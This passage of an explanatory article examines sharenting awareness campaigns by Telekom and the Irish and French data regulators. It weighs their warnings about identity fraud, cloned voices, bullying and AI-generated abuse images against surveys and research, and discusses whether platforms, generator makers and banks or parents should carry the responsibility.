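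This is a relative increase, and the agency did not publish the starting level. It could be a rise from 16% to 19% of non-customers, for example, or from 3.2% to 3.8%. The agency also gave no figures for competitors or for the effect of Telekom's other advertising at the time, so the campaign's contribution is unclear.

The Eurobest entry reports two other brand results. In the Appinio survey, 62% of parents who were not customers agreed that Telekom's commitment to data safety would make them consider the company in future. In Telekom's regular brand tracking, the corporate social responsibility score rose by three percentage points during the campaign. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but the method also matters, since people who have just watched a moving film tend to give much warmer answers than the general public. The same caution applies to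 the parents who promised to change how they share photos.

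## How the film's warnings compare with later evidence, 2024 to 2026

When the film came out, there was little evidence of how often sharenting actually harmed children. For *Online sharenting* (2023), Lavorgna, Tartari and Ugwudike searched English-language media from 2011 to 2021 for cases in which posts by parents or other relatives had led to harm to a child. The search returned 1,379 items, but only 32 articles described real victims, in 57 cases. Four cases involved harassment or bullying, four involved sexual abuse images, and one involved identity theft. In another 13, a parent posted even though the child had objected to appearing online.

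The researchers acknowledged that journalists hear about only some of these cases. Influencers had posted the material in 21 of the 57 cases, so the sample is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary families. The sample also ends before AI image generators became widely available. Since then, evidence has grown much more for some of Ella's four warnings than for others.

### Identity fraud and the single photo

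Telekom's claim that one photo is enough for identity theft would be true only if the photo also revealed the child's name, date of birth and address. A birthday banner with the child's name and age outside a recognisable house could do that, but few family photos show so much. Captions, tags and the parent's profile usually reveal more than the photo itself.

In the autumn 2025 survey for *DPC & CNIL Sharenting Research*, O’Leary and Marechal (2026) asked Irish and French parents who shared content about their children whether they had ever included such details.

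| Detail ever included | Ireland (773 sharers) | France (729 sharers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies, such as the name of a sports club | 28% | 22% |
| Child's age | 24% | 26% |
| School name or uniform | 15% | 6% |
| Child's full name | 12% | 8% |
| Information about health | 10% | 8% |
| Home location or address | 7% | 5% |
| None of these | 46% | 51% |

By their own account, at most 7% of the Irish sharers and 5% of the French ones had revealed a name, an age and an address. The true figures may be higher, because parents forget old posts and overlook details in the background. Parents who post under their own names often reveal the child's surname, and a caption such as "six today" reveals the date of birth. Frequent posters also reveal more. Among the only 85 Irish parents who shared daily or almost daily, 29% had included the child's full name and 22% the home location.

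It remains unclear how often criminals use such details. Mind Matters (2019) quotes the Children's Commissioner for England, who had "heard reports" of people storing children's data until the children turned 18, then applying for loans and credit cards in their names. This is hearsay and includes no figures. Criminals can also get the details elsewhere, and the same article mentions an FBI warning about the data that educational technology companies collect on pupils. In the United States, a thief's main target is the child's Social Security number, which parents have little reason to post. *Child Identity Theft*, a survey report from the review site Security.org, did not examine whether parents' rules on internet use made any difference.

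The evidence may improve soon. Babies whose parents posted their photos on Facebook in 2008 turned 18 in 2026, so the first children with a lifelong online record are only now old enough to borrow money. If fraudsters have been storing their details, fraud cases should start to appear in the next few years.

### Cloned voices, bullying and memes

Phone scams with cloned voices exist, but research on sharenting barely covers them. Lavorgna and colleagues' categories of harm do not include voice cloning, and the Irish and French survey asked parents about AI and deepfakes made from photos, not recordings. Recordings that could be used for cloning are available, since 64% of Irish parents who shared content about their children and 56% of French parents who did so had posted videos of them.

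A scammer would also need the parents' phone number and a believable emergency. An emergency is harder to fake for a nine-year-old, whose parents usually know where she is, than for a teenager who is out alone. Teenagers also post videos of themselves, so a confirmed case might not have begun with a parent's post. Ella's second warning is plausible, but nobody has published a count of scams that use a child's voice from a family video.

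Bullying is much better documented, but its connection with parents' photos is not. More than a third of young people across 30 countries have been cyberbullied, according to UNICEF figures cited in the European Commission's *Are parents sharing too much online*. The figure comes from a 2019 poll and covers all kinds of bullying, including insults and rumours without pictures. Classmates can also take embarrassing photos themselves or copy them from the victim's own account.

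The Irish and French survey offers a little evidence about parents' posts. About one in seven parents who posted about their children had regretted a post. Of those with regrets, 8% in Ireland and 7% in France mentioned negative comments about the images, or roughly one in a hundred of all the parents who posted. However, parents may not hear about teasing at school, and many of the children were too young for their classmates to search for them online.

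The film also leaves out humiliation by parents. In nine of the 57 cases that Lavorgna and colleagues found, the bully was the child's parent, who had deliberately upset the child to get a bigger reaction on social media. Ella's parents are only careless, and the danger in the film comes from other people.

### Sexual images made from ordinary photos

Ella's warning about sexual abuse images has the strongest support. In September 2025 Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes such material, told the BBC that its staff had seen criminals boasting about making sexual images of any child they liked from "only a handful of normal, non-sexual images". Smith added in the BBC's *Children at risk of identity theft and fraud from 'sharenting'* that AI images can now be indistinguishable from real ones and that offenders could use them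 to blackmail a child. The campaign's emphasis on a single photo therefore fits this crime much better than identity theft.

Offenders' boasts do not show how many children are affected or who posted the original pictures. The child protection charity NSPCC polled 2,558 British parents for *1 in 5 UK parents know a child who’s been blackmailed online*, and 9% said their own child had been blackmailed online. That figure covers online blackmail in general, so it doesn't show how often an altered family photo was involved. Pamela Ugwudike, a criminologist at the University of Southampton, has pointed out that even primary school children can take pictures from social media to make deepfakes. In such cases, a classmate may have taken the picture from the victim's own profile.

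Ireland's Data Protection Commission states that parents originally published 50% of the children's photos and videos shared on paedophile forums, a widely repeated figure. The Commission took it from the website of its French counterpart, the CNIL, which credits an October 2024 report on generative AI by the Fondation pour l'enfance, a French children's charity. To measure this, researchers would have to trace a large sample of forum images back to the accounts where they first appeared. Neither the Commission nor the newspapers that repeated the figure describe any such work.

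Even if the 50% figure is right, it is a share of the pictures on the forums, not of the pictures parents post. Parents upload so many photos that a tiny fraction of them could make up half of the forum material. Parents can't tell from this figure how likely someone is to misuse a particular holiday photo.

The regulator also cites the Perspectus Global study for the claim that making a deepfake video of a child takes only 20 images. The study polled parents, and a poll of parents can't establish how many images the software needs, so the number must come from somewhere else. It also conflicts with Telekom's film, which started from one photo of the girl, and with the IWF's figure of a "handful". No fixed number of photos is safe, because the number needed depends on the software and keeps falling.

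### The University of Southampton study

Researchers at the University of Southampton made the most direct attempt to link sharenting to harm. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,013 British parents of under-18s, interviewed 30 parents in depth, and observed what parents revealed in social media groups. They published the results in a 2025 policy brief, *Harmful Sharenting in the UK*.

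In the survey, 45% of parents practised sharenting. One in six reported that their child had experienced identity theft, identity fraud, harassment, cyberbullying, contact from strangers, or a privacy breach. The brief does not state whether this is one in six of all the parents (about 169 families) or only of those who shared (about 76). The wording of the University of Southampton's press release, *Researchers campaign to raise awareness of ‘sharenting’ dangers* (2025), suggests all parents, in which case the figure includes children whose parents posted nothing.

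The brief also gives no separate figures for the six harms. A message from an unknown account and a fraudulent loan would each count once, although they differ greatly in seriousness and probably in frequency.

According to a photo caption in the release, the research has "proven" a direct link between sharenting and cybercrimes against children. The brief supports a weaker claim, that parents who shared often or took weak security precautions reported more harm to their children. The researchers did not publish the size of these differences. They also did not publish the rate of harm among children whose parents never share, the comparison most readers would want.

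The survey can't show that the posts caused the harm, because each family answered it only once. Families who post a lot may also have children who spend more time online, where bullies and strangers can reach them regardless of what their parents post. Age could also distort the result, since a teenager with a phone has had far more opportunity to be harassed than a baby. Parents who discover that someone has misused their child's name will rarely know where that person found it.

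Some coverage claimed more than the researchers did. The Christian campaign group CARE, in *Children at risk of online harm from parents sharing photos, study finds* (2025), wrote that one in six parents reported harm "as a result" of posting. The one-in-six figure supports only the claim that the children had experienced harms, which is what the BBC reported.

In the study, 82.7% of the parents who shared used private accounts, but the rate of reported harm did not differ significantly between private and public accounts. The researchers concluded that private settings give parents a false sense of security. One reason, Ugwudike explained, is that when a parent tags someone in a post, that person's friends can see the picture, copy it and share it again.

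That explanation is reasonable, but the survey is weak evidence that private settings are useless. Only about 80 of the sharers had public accounts, so by a rough calculation, the rates of harm for public and private accounts would have to differ by about nine percentage points to be statistically significant. Private accounts could have reduced the rate from 23% to 16%, for example, and the difference would not have been significant. Some parents may also have made their accounts private after something went wrong, which would make private accounts look riskier than they are.

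### "Pause Before You Post"

In November 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission launched its own film about sharenting, in partnership with the CNIL. The 40-second film introduces an eight-year-old girl named Éabha, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Sharenting*. The Irish agencies Core and Spark Foundry created the campaign, which ran in cinemas, on television and on social media, according to Adworld's *Core Campaign Highlights the Dangers of Sharenting* (2025). The CNIL used a version dubbed into French.

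Éabha is on an escalator in a shopping centre with her parents when a stranger greets her by name. Another wishes her a happy birthday and mentions photos from her party. A third man knows she plays football on Thursdays and hopes her father will collect her on time for once. He then looks through her father's posts and saves her picture to his phone.

The film has no deepfake, and a parent could easily have posted everything the strangers know. It demonstrates identity fraud better than Telekom's film because it shows how scattered details add up. It is also closer to what parents do, since hobbies were the most common personal detail in Irish posts. But its three strangers all recognise the same girl in the same building, which is about as contrived as Telekom's talking adult Ella. The scenario also depends on strangers seeing a parent's posts, and only 8% of Irish sharers said that anyone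 could typically see theirs.

The film had more than 30 million views on TikTok by early December, according to The Herald's *Viral campaign warns your child’s digital footprint starts with what you post* (2025), a South African report. Ireland has about 5.5 million people, so most of the views must have come from abroad or from people watching again. The Journal's *This 'terrifying' Irish ad about online child safety* (2025) quotes parents online who called the film "terrifying", and one who admitted to being "a major culprit". These comments show that some viewers recognised their own habits, but not whether they changed them.

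The regulators' survey can't show that either. Parents answered it between 28 October and 11 November 2025, and the results came out on 30 June 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC Sharenting Survey* (2026) says the answers reflect what parents knew before the commission's "hugely successful" film. They could serve as a baseline if the regulators repeat the questions.

Parents already knew about the main dangers:

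| Result | Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misuse of images by strangers as a risk | 66% | 65% |
| Saw AI or deepfakes made from photos as a risk | 55% | 44% |
| Saw later identity theft as a risk | 36% | 33% |
| Had never heard the word "sharenting" | 71% | 73% |
| Sharers who never or rarely asked their children's permission | 41% | 39% |
| Sharers who had blurred or covered children's faces | 14% | 24% |

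A typical parent would therefore learn little new about strangers and deepfakes from another frightening film. The film could do more by encouraging parents to ask permission before posting, which takes little effort.

The parents with the riskiest habits may be the hardest to persuade. In Ireland, 14% of sharers considered themselves "parent influencers", as did 10% in France. These parents were about three times as likely as other sharers both to post publicly and to have regretted a post. In Ireland, 20% of them shared partly to earn money, compared with 1% of other sharers.

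### Whether parents or companies should act

Both films ask parents to change their behaviour. The Irish regulator's advice in *Sharenting* (Data Protection Commission, 2025) includes using secure private messaging apps and limiting the audience for posts. But the regulator also has considerable power over companies. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

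The Southampton researchers want lawmakers to place more of the burden on platforms, and presented their proposals to MPs in November 2025. They recommend that the law require platforms to:

- make posts about children private by default
- restrict other users' ability to repost or screenshot them
- show a plain-language warning when a parent uploads such a post
- publish yearly figures on incidents linked to sharenting

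They also want a ban on algorithms that promote content about children to inappropriate audiences, and an independent ombudsman for harms involving children's data. Parents would still have a role, supported by a risk checklist and an awareness video.

The case for platform duties rests mainly on what parents can't control. In *‘Only people we’re friends with can see the posts’*, Ugwudike, Roth and colleagues (2026) found from the 30 interviews that parents had a limited understanding of how tagging, sharing and recommendation algorithms can bypass their precautions, and that they found the platforms' privacy policies inaccessible. A University of Huddersfield thesis, *Exploring Parents Sharing Of Children's Personal Information On Online Social Networks*, similarly found that parents choose their audiences deliberately, but that opaque privacy tools and designs that encourage sharing make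 this harder. If that is right, telling parents to be careful will achieve little, because most already try to be.

The opposing case is that nobody can copy a family photo from the internet if the family never put it there. Parents can act without waiting for a new law, and they alone know whether a child minds. Some of the proposed duties would also be easy to get around. A platform can block screenshots, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen with another phone. WhatsApp, the most common channel for sharenting in both Ireland and France, encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, which makes it hard to add warnings based on what a picture shows.

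Private-by-default posting may also change little, because more than four in five British parents who post about their children already use private accounts, and the Southampton team's survey found no significant benefit from them. The proposal could still protect the remaining families, but limits on tagging and resharing would address the weakness the researchers identified. Yearly incident figures may be the most useful proposal, because they could begin to show how often parents' posts lead to harm.

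None of the Southampton brief's 16 recommendations places a duty on the companies that make image or voice generators. This is a serious gap because generators are central to the best-supported of Ella's warnings. A parent who stops posting removes only one source of pictures, since schools, sports clubs, classmates and the child may supply others. Preventing a generator from making sexual images of children protects them no matter who took the photo, although offenders can run downloadable models on their own computers and remove the restrictions.

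Banks bear some of the responsibility for identity fraud. A lender that accepts a name, a birthday and a mother's maiden name as proof of identity is relying on facts that relatives have always known and many families now post. Better checks would protect people whose parents overshared years ago, whom awareness campaigns can't help. Barclays, which made the two-thirds forecast, was better placed than most to improve those checks.
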